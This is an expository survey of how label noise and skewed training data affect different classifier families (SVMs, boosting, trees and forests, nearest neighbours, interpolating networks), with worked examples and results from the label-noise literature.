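# How sensitivity to noisy and biased training data varies across model classes

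## Kinds of error in training data and how sensitivity is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes, such as whether a message is spam or a scan shows a tumour. People, sensors and other programs supply the labels, and some of the labels are wrong. A dataset can also have correct labels but an unrepresentative mix of cases. Sensitivity is how much worse a trained model performs because of such defects. On the same flawed data, one learning algorithm may lose much of its accuracy and another very little. The algorithm, the pattern of the errors and the number of examples all affect sensitivity, and their effects are easy to confuse.

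A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The kernel version first transforms the inputs implicitly, which lets the boundary curve. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, trained one after another, each with extra weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features (its recorded properties), and a random forest takes a vote among many trees, each grown on a different random resample of the data. Nearest-neighbour classifiers store the training set and give a new case the majority label among the stored cases closest to it. Neural networks pass the input through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the examples. Pretrained transformers, the kind of neural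 network behind current language models, are first trained on a very large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a particular task.

### Types of error

Label noise is the presence of training examples whose recorded label differs from the correct one. The flip rate, written ρ, is the probability that an example's recorded label is wrong. With two classes, 0 and 1, ρ0 is the flip rate for examples that truly belong to class 0, and ρ1 is the rate for those that truly belong to class 1.

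*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) summarises a scheme by Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen that sorts label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Noise "completely at random" depends on neither the true class nor the features, as when a typist entering hospital records hits the wrong key once in a hundred entries, whatever the diagnosis. It is called symmetric if every wrong class is also equally likely. Noise "at random", more commonly called class-conditional noise, depends on the true class. For example, doctors overlook a mild infection more often than they diagnose one in a healthy patient, so the error rate for infected patients, ρ1, exceeds the rate for healthy ones, ρ0. Noise "not at random" depends on the features as well, as when someone labelling handwritten digits misreads scrawled sevens but labels neat ones correctly.

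Biased noise is label noise concentrated in one subgroup and in one direction, as when a lender's staff record reliable borrowers from one district as bad risks. Skewed data has classes, groups or correlations that differ from those in the data the model will be used on, though its labels may all be correct. For example, if every cow in a collection of animal photographs stands on grass, a model trained on the collection may rely on the grass to identify cows.

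Features can contain errors too. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) cites experiments by Ross Quinlan on learning classification rules, in which wrong labels generally did more harm than wrong feature values. Most of the theory since then is about label errors.

### What flipped labels do to the best decision

Let η be the true probability that a case with given features belongs to class 1. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 wherever the features do not settle the matter. The record can read 1 in two ways: the case belongs to class 1 and its label survived, which has probability (1 − ρ1)η, or it belongs to class 0 and its label flipped, which has probability ρ0(1 − η). Adding the two gives

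probability of a recorded 1 = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which both flip rates may vary from case to case. The proof requires ρ0 + ρ1 to be below 1. When the sum is 1, the term in η vanishes and the labels carry no information.

On clean data, the best classifier chooses class 1 wherever η exceeds 0.5. A flexible model trained on unlimited noisy data chooses class 1 wherever the *recorded* probability exceeds 0.5. Under symmetric noise, that condition is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η > 0.5, which rearranges to (1 − 2ρ)η > (1 − 2ρ)/2. For any ρ below 50%, the common factor cancels to leave η > 0.5, so the boundary is the same as on clean data, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

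Unequal flip rates move the decision threshold. Suppose class 0 is always labeled correctly (ρ0 = 0) but 30% of class 1 is recorded as class 0 (ρ1 = 0.3). If η is the true probability of class 1, the recorded probability is 0.7η, which passes 0.5 only when η passes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Every case with η between 0.5 and 0.71 therefore gets the wrong decision. The effect on accuracy depends on how many such cases there are, and there are hardly any when the features determine the class almost completely. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) restates a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi that, when both rates are below one half, the noise multiplies the lowest achievable error by at most 1 + 2|ρ0 − ρ1| / (1 − 2 max(ρ0, ρ1)), which is 2.5 in this example.

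With more than two classes, symmetric noise is milder still. Priebe and colleagues prove that with K classes the best decision stays the same at any flip rate below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. At a flip rate of 80%, for example, the correct label still appears 20% of the time, while each of the nine wrong ones appears about 9% of the time. If all the errors in a class go to one particular wrong class, the limit drops back to 50%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives a formula for an intermediate case, in which examples of every other class are mislabeled as class i at a rate e_i specific to that label. The recorded probability of class i is then e_i plus (1 − the sum of all the rates) times its true probability. Classes with higher rates gain recorded probability relative to the others, which can change the decision.

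Menon and colleagues show that noise that depends on the features also leaves the best boundary unchanged if, at every point, both classes have the same flip rate and that rate is below 50%. An average flip rate below 50% is not enough. Angluin and Laird construct a case with two kinds of item, both truly positive. One kind makes up 10% of the population and has a flip rate of 60%, while the other makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 48%. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, but the rule that best matches the recorded labels classifies every item of the smaller kind as negative.

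All of this assumes that the flips are random. Learning is much harder when an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt and how. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy under random flips at rates bounded below one half, whereas in several adversarial models no algorithm can get its error much below the noise rate.

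### The cost in examples

These formulas do not include the model class and describe what a sufficiently flexible learner reaches with unlimited data. Real learners have limited flexibility and limited data. The setting of Angluin and Laird is the easiest place to see how much extra data is needed because of noise. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

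When symmetric noise flips a fraction ρ of labels, a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases disagrees with the recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total disagreement rate is d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ, or ρ + d(1 − 2ρ). For a correct rule and a rule with 10% error, the rates are 0 and 10% on clean labels, 20% and 26% at ρ = 0.2, and 40% and 42% at ρ = 0.4. Noise multiplies the gap between the rates by 1 − 2ρ, and the sample needed to tell the two rules apart grows with the inverse square of the gap. The usual rule of thumb is therefore that symmetric noise requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples, or 2.8 times at ρ = 0.2, 25 times at ρ = 0.4 and 100 times at ρ = 0.45.

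That factor comes from guarantees, so it is more a guide to scaling than a forecast for any given model. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, prove minimum sample sizes that hold for every algorithm. For common families of rules, such as flat boundaries, a constant flip rate makes the required sample grow faster, by a logarithmic factor, as the target error shrinks. van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, study a broad class of corruptions, including label noise, that a known linear transformation can undo. They show that with a suitably corrected loss (the penalty that training minimises), the guaranteed error still falls with the square root of the number of examples, but with a worse constant. They therefore suggest ranking data sources by price times the square of that constant. By the rough factor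 above, labels with a 20% flip rate are better value than clean ones only if they cost less than about 36% as much.

More data does not correct the shifted threshold in the example with ρ1 = 0.3. It only makes the estimate of that threshold, 0.71, more precise. More data compensates for symmetric noise because the errors cancel, but class-conditional errors do not fully cancel unless someone estimates the flip rates and corrects for them.

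Computation is a separate obstacle. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete (no known method does it efficiently in general), even for simple conjunctions of yes-or-no features. Practical algorithms therefore minimise a more tractable substitute, such as a smooth penalty that grows with the size of each mistake. Much of the difference between model classes comes from the choice of substitute, since a few wrong labels may shift the solution a long way under one and barely change it under another.

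### Noise sweeps

The standard experiment is the noise sweep, which trains the same model repeatedly with increasing amounts of injected error and tests it each time on clean data. This produces a curve of performance against flip rate, and the slope of the curve describes sensitivity better than any single point on it.

Menon and colleagues ran a small experiment on images of handwritten zeros and nines. They first removed images close to the boundary between the two digits, so that a flat boundary could separate the rest perfectly. They then flipped training labels with a probability that rose towards the boundary, to imitate the mistakes a human labeller makes on ambiguous shapes. They compared ridge regression, a linear model fitted by least squares, with the Isotron, which also fits a linear score but learns the curve that converts the score into a probability. They averaged each result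 over 25 independent rounds of corruption.

| Training labels flipped | Ridge regression, accuracy on clean test labels | Isotron, accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 11.8% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| 26.6% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| 37.7% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| 43.8% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

Ridge regression does better than the Isotron at 12% noise but worse at 27%, so a comparison at only one of these flip rates would give the wrong ranking for the other. Both models fall well short of the theoretical result that this kind of noise leaves the boundary unchanged, because the training set is finite and the labels near the boundary are close to random.

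How much a sweep reveals depends on the errors it injects. Frénay and Kabán noted that very few real datasets have their mislabelled examples identified, so most experimenters inject artificial noise, usually random or class-conditional. They also considered it an open question which kind is most realistic. Real datasets already contain errors before any are injected, so the zero point of a sweep is seldom free of noise, and wrong labels in the test set distort the whole curve.

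### Accuracy, ranking, calibration and subgroup error

The choice of performance measure can reverse a conclusion about sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a fixed threshold. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen member of class 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen member of class 0.

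Class-conditional noise can reduce accuracy without changing AUC. The probability that a case is recorded as positive increases linearly with η, so both probabilities rank cases in the same order. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) note that the best classifiers for clean and noisy data have the same ROC curve, and only the threshold at each point differs. The model therefore needs a new threshold but no retraining, though choosing the threshold requires some clean labels or a good estimate of the flip rates. They also cite a proof that balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, is the only measure based on those two rates for which optimising on noisy data always gives the clean optimum under this kind of noise.

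Feature-dependent noise can change how cases rank without affecting accuracy. For example, a patient with η = 0.9 whose label flips 40% of the time has a 0.58 probability of being recorded as positive. A patient with η = 0.7 whose label never flips has a probability of 0.70, so the noise reverses their order. Both probabilities remain above 0.5, so accuracy is unaffected. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if, roughly, the noise is heaviest where the true class is most uncertain.

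Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Among the cases that a calibrated model scores at 0.8, 80% belong to class 1. Even symmetric noise disrupts calibration. At ρ = 0.2, a model that fits the recorded probabilities perfectly gives 0.8 to cases that are certain to be class 1 and 0.2 to cases that are certain not to be, though its accuracy and AUC remain the best attainable. This does no harm if the cut-off is 0.5. But a clinic that used the model to recall every patient with more than a 10% risk would recall everybody, because no score falls below 0.2. The clinic would need a cut-off of 0.26 instead. Noise also distorts estimates of how common a condition is. If 1% of patients have a disease and 5% of labels flip in each direction, the recorded prevalence is 5.9%.

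The simplest subgroup measures are the error rate within each group and worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group. Fairness research adds comparisons between groups. Demographic parity holds when the model gives favourable decisions at equal rates, equal opportunity when those who merit a favourable decision get one at equal rates, and equalised odds when the false-positive rates match as well. Averages barely reflect biased noise. Suppose the lender's mistreated district supplies 10% of applicants, half of them reliable, and staff recorded 30% of the reliable ones as bad risks. Only 1.5% of all labels are then wrong. If the model can recognise the district from the application, its threshold there shifts to 0.71, and even a fall in the district's accuracy from 90% to 75% would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

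Authors use the word "robust" for different findings, and a model can be robust in one sense but not in another. The word can mean that the model still learns a useful rule from damaged data, as the lender's model plainly does. It can also mean that average accuracy holds up, which is what a noise sweep usually reports, and here too the lender would see little wrong. Neither finding shows whether particular groups or inputs suffer, as reliable applicants from the affected district do in the lender's case.

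## Theory of margin-based, boosted and tree-based classifiers

Symmetric label noise below 50% does not change the best decision boundary, but many algorithms trained on the noisy labels learn a different one. How far their boundary moves depends on the loss function they minimise in place of the number of mistakes, the boundary shapes the model can form, and the distribution of the data.

### The hinge loss on three points

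A linear support vector machine gives each case a score, f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The margin of a training example is its label times its score. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for each unit the margin falls below 1. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty on the length of the weight vector w. Cases that score exactly +1 or −1 lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so smaller weights mean a wider gap between the classes. A larger λ favours a wider gap over a closer fit to the training data.

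The hinge loss has no upper limit. It is 1 for an example on the boundary and 12 for an example with a margin of −11, whereas a count of mistakes adds at most 1 for either. An easy example far from the boundary therefore has a very large loss when its label is wrong, and it can outweigh many correctly labelled examples near the boundary.

*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) gives a one-dimensional example with negatives at 5 and 10, a positive at 11, and no weight penalty. On clean labels, f(x) = 2x − 21 gives scores of −11, −1 and 1, so every margin is at least 1 and the loss is zero.

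If each label flips with probability 0.3, a point with margin m has an expected loss of 0.7 × max(0, 1 − m) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 + m), which is lowest at m = 1, where it equals 0.6. The line that had zero loss without noise gives the point at 5 a margin of 11. That point's loss is 12 when its label flips, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The total expected loss for the three points is 4.8.

Flattening the line reduces that loss. The line f(x) = (x − 8)/3 has the lowest expected loss and gives the points at 5, 10 and 11 scores of −1, 2/3 and 1. The points at 5 and 11 contribute 0.6 each and the point at 10 contributes 1.27, for a total of 2.47. But the boundary is at 8, so the point at 10 is misclassified. Lines that classify all three points correctly can approach a total of 2.52, with the boundary just above 10, but cannot go below it. Because these are expected losses, more noisy copies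 of each point would not correct the mistake.

Manwani and Sastry repeated this analysis with the exponential loss, which AdaBoost (the best-known boosting algorithm) minimises, and with the logistic loss of logistic regression. The table adds the squared loss, solved with the ordinary least-squares formula.

| Loss | Penalty at margin m | Boundary with clean labels | Boundary at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
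| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 10.50 | 8.31 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 10.51 | 9.86 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 10.14 | 10.14 |

For the exponential and logistic losses, the slope of the line was fixed at 1 and only the constant varied, so the sizes of the shifts are not strictly comparable. All three of those boundaries still end up below 10.

Symmetric noise does not move the boundary of a linear classifier trained with the squared loss, although this loss grows faster than the hinge loss for large mistakes. The lack of an upper limit on a loss therefore only partly explains its sensitivity to noise. Manwani and Sastry prove that symmetric noise at rate ρ multiplies the least-squares solution by 1 − 2ρ, which rescales every score without changing its sign. This protection depends on the noise being symmetric. In their example with non-symmetric noise,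 they placed 36 points evenly around a circle, with the upper half positive and the lower half negative. They then flipped labels at a rate of 40% in two opposite arcs of six points each, leaving the other labels correct. The least-squares boundary tilted and misclassified four of the 36 points.

### Why boosting is a hard case

Boosting builds a weighted vote, F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …, over simple base classifiers. Each round picks one base classifier and adjusts its weight α to reduce the sum of φ(margin) over the training examples, where the potential φ falls as the margin rises. An example's influence on the next round is the steepness of φ at its current margin. For AdaBoost, φ(m) = e^(−m) and the influence is also e^(−m), so an example with a margin of −3 has about 400 times the influence of one with a margin of +3. If an easy example is mislabelled, its margin against the wrong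 label becomes more negative as the vote improves, and its influence grows exponentially.

Later boosters such as LogitBoost use potentials that rise only linearly for large mistakes, which caps the influence of any one example. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that this cap is not enough to protect against random label noise in the worst case.

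The theorem in "Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters" covers any potential that is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approaches zero for large margins. This includes the potentials of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. For any such potential and any flip rate above 0 and below 50%, there is a set of four examples that some weighted vote of two base classifiers labels correctly with a positive margin. However, the vote with the lowest expected potential under symmetric noise mislabels two of the four, which is no better than random guessing.

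The construction uses points in the plane, and the two base classifiers simply return a point's two coordinates. All four examples are positive. One is at (1, 0), one is at (γ, 5γ) and two are at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the potential and the flip rate. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies every example correctly. The failure then comes about in stages:

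1. The example at (1, 0) has a margin equal to α₁. A large α₁ makes this example very costly whenever its label flips, so the noise keeps α₁ small.
2. With α₁ small, the other three examples have margins close to zero, and raising those margins becomes the main way to reduce the potential.
3. Each unit of α₂ adds 5γ to the margin of the example at (γ, 5γ) and takes γ from each of the two at (γ, −γ), a net gain of 3γ. The minimiser therefore puts weight on the second coordinate.
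4. Once α₂ exceeds α₁, both examples at (γ, −γ) have negative scores and the vote gets them wrong.

With AdaBoost's potential, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the minimum is at roughly α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. The example at (1, 0) then has a margin of 1.27, the one at (γ, 5γ) has a margin of 0.57, and the two at (γ, −γ) have margins of −0.04, so those two are misclassified. The theorem does not formally cover the hinge loss, because that loss has a corner at a margin of 1, but on these four examples its minimum is at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3.8 and misclassifies the same two examples.

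Long and Servedio also prove that two common precautions, stopping after a fixed number of rounds and limiting the sum of the absolute weights, do not help in general. Other boosting algorithms tolerate symmetric noise at any rate below 50%. They combine the base classifiers into a branching program, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can merge again, rather than minimising a convex potential of a weighted vote.

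### Losses that cancel symmetric noise

The contrast between the squared and hinge losses raises the question of which losses tolerate noise with any model. Write ℓ(f, y) for the loss of score f on label y. If the correct label is y, the recorded label is y with probability 1 − ρ and −y with probability ρ, so the expected loss is

(1 − ρ)ℓ(f, y) + ρℓ(f, −y).

Suppose the losses on the two labels always add up to the same constant:

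ℓ(f, +1) + ℓ(f, −1) = C for every score f.

Then ℓ(f, −y) is C − ℓ(f, y), and the expected loss becomes (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(f, y) + ρC. Averaging over all cases gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ρ)R + ρC,

where R is the average loss on clean labels. For any ρ below 50%, the noisy risk is a positive multiple of the clean one plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both, whatever the model class. Losses that meet the condition are called symmetric. The count of mistakes is one of them, with C = 1, and the formula then reduces to the disagreement rate that Angluin and Laird used.

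The argument fails under class-conditional noise because each class then has its own factor. With ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 0.3, the factors are 1 and 0.4, so minimising the noisy risk gives class 1 only 40% of its proper weight and again shifts the threshold to 0.71.

For the hinge loss, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2 when the score is between −1 and +1, and to 1 plus the score's absolute value outside that range. Symmetric noise therefore acts as an extra penalty on large scores, including correct ones. In the three-point example, the point at 5 had a score of −11 under the perfect line, and flattening the line avoided the penalty with the least added loss.

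Removing the floor at zero from the hinge loss leaves 1 − margin, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) named the unhinged loss. Its values for the two labels, 1 − f and 1 + f, always add up to 2. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proves that it is the only convex loss whose two values have a constant sum C, apart from rescaling and added constants, because if ℓ(f, +1) and C − ℓ(f, +1) are both convex, ℓ(f, +1) must be a straight line. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because this loss keeps falling below zero as the margin grows, so the reward for confident correct scores offsets the penalty for confident wrong ones. The weights must be limited when using it, since otherwise the loss could fall without end.

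The classifier that minimises the unhinged loss has a weight vector that points in the direction of the average of label times features. It classifies a new case by whether the case's total similarity is greater to the positive or the negative examples. Noise at rate ρ multiplies the average vector by 1 − 2ρ, which shortens it without changing its direction. In trials on data like Long and Servedio's, with 800 training examples, van Rooyen and colleagues measured an average error for the hinge loss of 15% at ρ = 0.1 and 42% at ρ = 0.4. The classifier trained with the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate.

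An ordinary support vector machine can behave in the same way if its weight penalty, λ, is strong enough. van Rooyen and colleagues show that once λ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector, the solution is identical to the unhinged one, because every score then lies between −1 and +1, where the hinge loss is a straight line. With smooth convex potentials, the solution approaches the same classifier as λ grows. The result applies when the penalty is on the squared length of the weights. Long and Servedio's theorem rules out a similar general guarantee for a limit on the sum of the absolute weights.

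Tolerance of this kind guarantees only that noise makes the classifier no worse than it would have been on clean labels. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, construct data on which the unhinged loss does no better than chance even when every label is correct. A quarter of the cases are at (1, 0), a quarter are almost at (0, 1), and half are at (γ, −2γ) for a small γ. All are positive, and a boundary through the origin can classify them perfectly. However, the cases near the origin contribute little to the average vector, which points roughly along the diagonal. It gives those cases a negative score, so the error rate is 50% with or without noise. Strong regularisation carries the same risk because it leads to the same classifier.

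Some symmetric losses have an upper limit, such as the sigmoid loss, a smoothed version of the count of mistakes. They are not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Non-convex losses are also not always tolerant of noise. In the same trials, the t-logistic loss, a non-convex relative of the logistic loss, averaged 22% error at ρ = 0.3.

### How much of the failure is due to the linear model

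Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute the usual reading of Long and Servedio's theorem, which attributes boosting's failure under label noise to the convex loss or the boosting procedure. They designed a booster that follows the same general procedure but can build several kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails when it builds linear separators, but with the same losses it finds the best possible prediction at every flip rate below 50% when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. The abstract of the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), attributes the failure to the linear model class alone.

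The result shows that the theorem depends on the linear model, but it is weak evidence that boosted trees resist noise in practice. Every example in the data is positive, so a tree with no splits classifies them all correctly by predicting the majority label. A linear classifier with a constant term would do the same, and van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the construction works only without one. Mansour and colleagues also train on every point in the problem, so their analysis leaves out the main danger of a flexible model, which is fitting the wrong labels in a limited sample.

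Long and Servedio had already explained the role of the linear form in 2009. A linear vote cannot change one point's score without affecting others, so it may have to choose between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones. A flexible model can give every point its own score. In the three-point example, with the same loss function and flip rate, adding x² as a second feature allows scores of −1, −1 and +1. These scores classify every point correctly and reduce the expected hinge loss to 0.6 per point, or 1.8 in total.

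*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) makes the general case for flexible models. It studies consistency, which means that the error rate approaches the lowest achievable one as the training set grows. For symmetric noise, where each label is flipped with probability ρ, it proves that any classifier's excess error above that minimum on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy labels, or 2.5 times at ρ = 0.3. A method that is consistent for noisy labels is therefore also consistent for clean ones. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are consistent in this sense if the number of neighbours grows suitably with the data, and support vector machines are under conditions on the kernel and the features. Under stronger assumptions, noise does not slow the rate at which the excess error of support vector machines shrinks.

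Cannings and colleagues say this contradicts Manwani and Sastry's claim that support vector machines perform poorly with noisy labels, but the two results concern different situations. Manwani and Sastry restrict the model to a linear boundary and show that unlimited data does not fix the problem. The consistency theorem applies to a model that can approximate any boundary, and it assumes enough data for the label errors around each point to average out. A kernel machine trained on a few hundred examples may not fit either situation well.

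Linear discriminant analysis, an older linear method, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud and computes its boundary from the average of each cloud, their common spread and the share of cases in each class. Cannings and colleagues prove that under symmetric noise it is almost never consistent unless the classes are equally common. They simulated two such clouds centred at −1 and +1, with 10% of cases in class 1 and ρ = 0.3. The best boundary is at 1.10 and has an error rate of 7.0%. In the noisy data, 34% of cases carry the label 1, and the class averages shift towards each other. The standard formula then puts the boundary at about 2.01, with an error rate of 8.6% however large the sample. Manwani and Sastry had proved that a close relative, Fisher's linear discriminant, is noise-tolerant. The noise leaves the direction of the boundary unchanged in both methods, but linear discriminant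 analysis computes its threshold from class shares that the noise has distorted.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree does not minimise a sum of losses over scores, so neither Long and Servedio's theorem nor the condition for symmetric losses applies to it directly. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) analyses the two steps of learning a tree, choosing the splits and labelling the leaves.

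Most trees choose a split by comparing how mixed the classes are before and after it. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of class 1 in a node. The gain from a split is the parent's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of the two children. In a large node, symmetric noise at rate ρ changes p to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, and the Gini impurity becomes (1 − 2ρ)² times its clean value plus 2ρ(1 − ρ). The added constant cancels in the gain, so noise multiplies the gain of every split by the same factor, (1 − 2ρ)², which is 0.16 at ρ = 0.3, and does not change which split is best.

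Entropy, another common measure of impurity, lacks this guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues describe a node where the split with the highest gain on clean data separates off a group with 1% positives. At ρ = 0.4, that group appears to be 40% positive, and a different split has the highest gain. They consider such cases unusual, since in most of their simulations noise did not change which split had the highest gain.

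The leaves take a majority vote, and here the number of examples in each leaf is decisive. In a leaf where every example truly belongs to one class, the vote goes wrong if more than half of the labels have flipped. For three examples at ρ = 0.3, the probability of two or three flips is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Examples in the leaf | Wrong vote at ρ = 0.2 | Wrong vote at ρ = 0.3 | Wrong vote at ρ = 0.4 |
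|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 22% | 35% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 7.8% | 25% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 15% |

When a tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, many mislabeled examples end up in small leaves of their own. More training data does not fix this, because the tree grows more leaves. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this on simulated checkerboard data. Trees trained on 20,000 examples with very small leaves remained sensitive to noise, while requiring at least 50 examples per leaf was enough to cope with 30% noise.

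Leaves that contain both classes need many more examples. If d is the difference between the two class shares in the leaf, Ghosh and colleagues prove that 2 ln(1/δ) / (d²(1 − 2ρ)²) examples suffice to keep the probability of a wrong vote below δ. At a noise rate of ρ = 0.3 and δ = 1%, that is 58 examples for a pure leaf and about 1,440 for a leaf split 60 to 40. They describe the bounds as loose, but the dependence on ρ matched their experiment fairly well. Under the formula, 40% noise requires nine times as much data as 20% noise. On the checkerboard, the trees needed about 400 examples to reach 95% accuracy at 20% noise and about 4,000 at 40%.

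In a random forest, averaging adds a second layer of protection. Suppose the predictions of a single tree vary by σ² from one noisy training set to another, and the correlation between any two trees is c. The average of N trees then has variance

cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/N.

With c = 0.3 and 100 trees, this is about 31% of the variance of a single tree, and adding more trees can reduce it only to 30%. The trees share some mistakes because they learn from overlapping resamples of the same labels. Choosing splits from random subsets of features reduces the correlation, so averaging removes more of the variance.

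Averaging cannot remove an error that all the trees share, such as the shifted threshold that class-conditional noise gives to every large leaf. Boosted trees lack even a forest's protection against random errors, because each new tree concentrates on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, including some that count as wrong only because they are mislabeled.

### From worst cases to ordinary data

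Long and Servedio's theorem guarantees that a bad dataset exists for each potential and each flip rate. It does not establish that one dataset is bad for all of them, or that bad datasets are common. The construction is also sensitive to its parameters. With AdaBoost's potential and ρ = 0.1, doubling γ from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the minimiser classify all four examples correctly. The unhinged loss also suggests that failure on one dataset need not carry over to others. It does no better than chance in one simple case, but Long and Servedio note that it has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

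The favorable theorems have a similar limitation. Consistency concerns the limit of infinite sample size, and the guarantees for trees assume large leaves and symmetric noise. Neither result can be used to predict whether a support vector machine or a forest will lose more accuracy on 5,000 loan applications with 10% of the labels wrong. That depends on the distribution of margins, which is unknown before training, and on settings such as λ and the minimum leaf size.

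The counterexamples are useful mainly for showing when to expect trouble. In both the three-point example and Long and Servedio's construction, some cases lie far from the boundary and others very close to it, and the model is too rigid to score the two groups separately. Ordinary datasets can have the same structure. A fraud dataset, for example, may contain many obvious cases and a few borderline ones, and a linear model trained on it with a weak penalty on the weights would be vulnerable to the same problem.

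## Theory of networks that fit their training data exactly

Unlike the linear vote in Long and Servedio's construction, a large neural network has enough adjustable weights to give every training example its recorded label, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation. Networks that interpolate noisy data often classify most new cases correctly, although textbook statistics predicts that they will do badly because they have fitted the noise along with the pattern. The theory explains this accuracy partly by how far the influence of a wrong label spreads and partly by how late in training the network fits it.

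### How far a wrong label reaches

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier also interpolates, since each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the features fully determine the class and ρ = 0.2. The neighbours of a new case far from the boundary all truly belong to its class, but the classifier copies the label of the closest one, which is wrong 20% of the time. More data brings the neighbour closer but does not make its label more reliable.

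A vote of 15 neighbours averages out the errors, as a large leaf in a decision tree does, and is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. At ρ = 0.4 the same vote is wrong 21% of the time, which is why the consistency result of Cannings and colleagues requires the number of neighbours to grow.

The 15-neighbour vote does not reproduce its training labels, but a classifier can reproduce them and still average over neighbours. One such method weights every training label by its closeness to the new case. The weight becomes infinite at distance zero, so at a training point the method returns the recorded label. A short distance away it averages over many neighbours, so a wrong label affects predictions only in a small region around it, where few new cases fall.

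*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) sorts learning methods by the error they approach as the number of training examples grows without limit and the noise level stays the same.

| Type | Classification error in the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest achievable | Nearest neighbours with a slowly growing vote; the spiky weighted average |
| Tempered | Above the lowest achievable, but better than chance | One nearest neighbour, or any fixed number |
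| Catastrophic | No better than chance | Models with exactly as many parameters as examples |

In regression, where the model predicts a number, catastrophic overfitting means that the error grows without limit. The usual example is a polynomial with one coefficient per data point, which passes through every point but swings wildly between them.

### When a linear model can absorb noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when a linear model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The paper studies the shortest one, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

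The answer depends on how the variance of the features is spread over different directions. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for the variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest. The k directions with the largest variance carry the useful signal, and the rest form a tail. The effective number of directions in the tail is

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …),

which equals p if the tail consists of p directions with the same variance. The cut-off k\* is the smallest k for which the total variance of the tail, divided by its largest single variance, is at least a constant times the number of examples n. Up to constant factors, label noise with variance σ² then adds

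σ² (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

to the prediction error. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 equal minor ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 10,000 minor directions it is 0.11.

The model fits each label error by adding small weights to very many directions in which the inputs vary little. A new example has its own random values in those directions, so the weights' contributions to its prediction largely cancel. The overfitting is benign if these directions far outnumber the training examples and have little total variance. With too much variance, the model would also use them to fit the signal.

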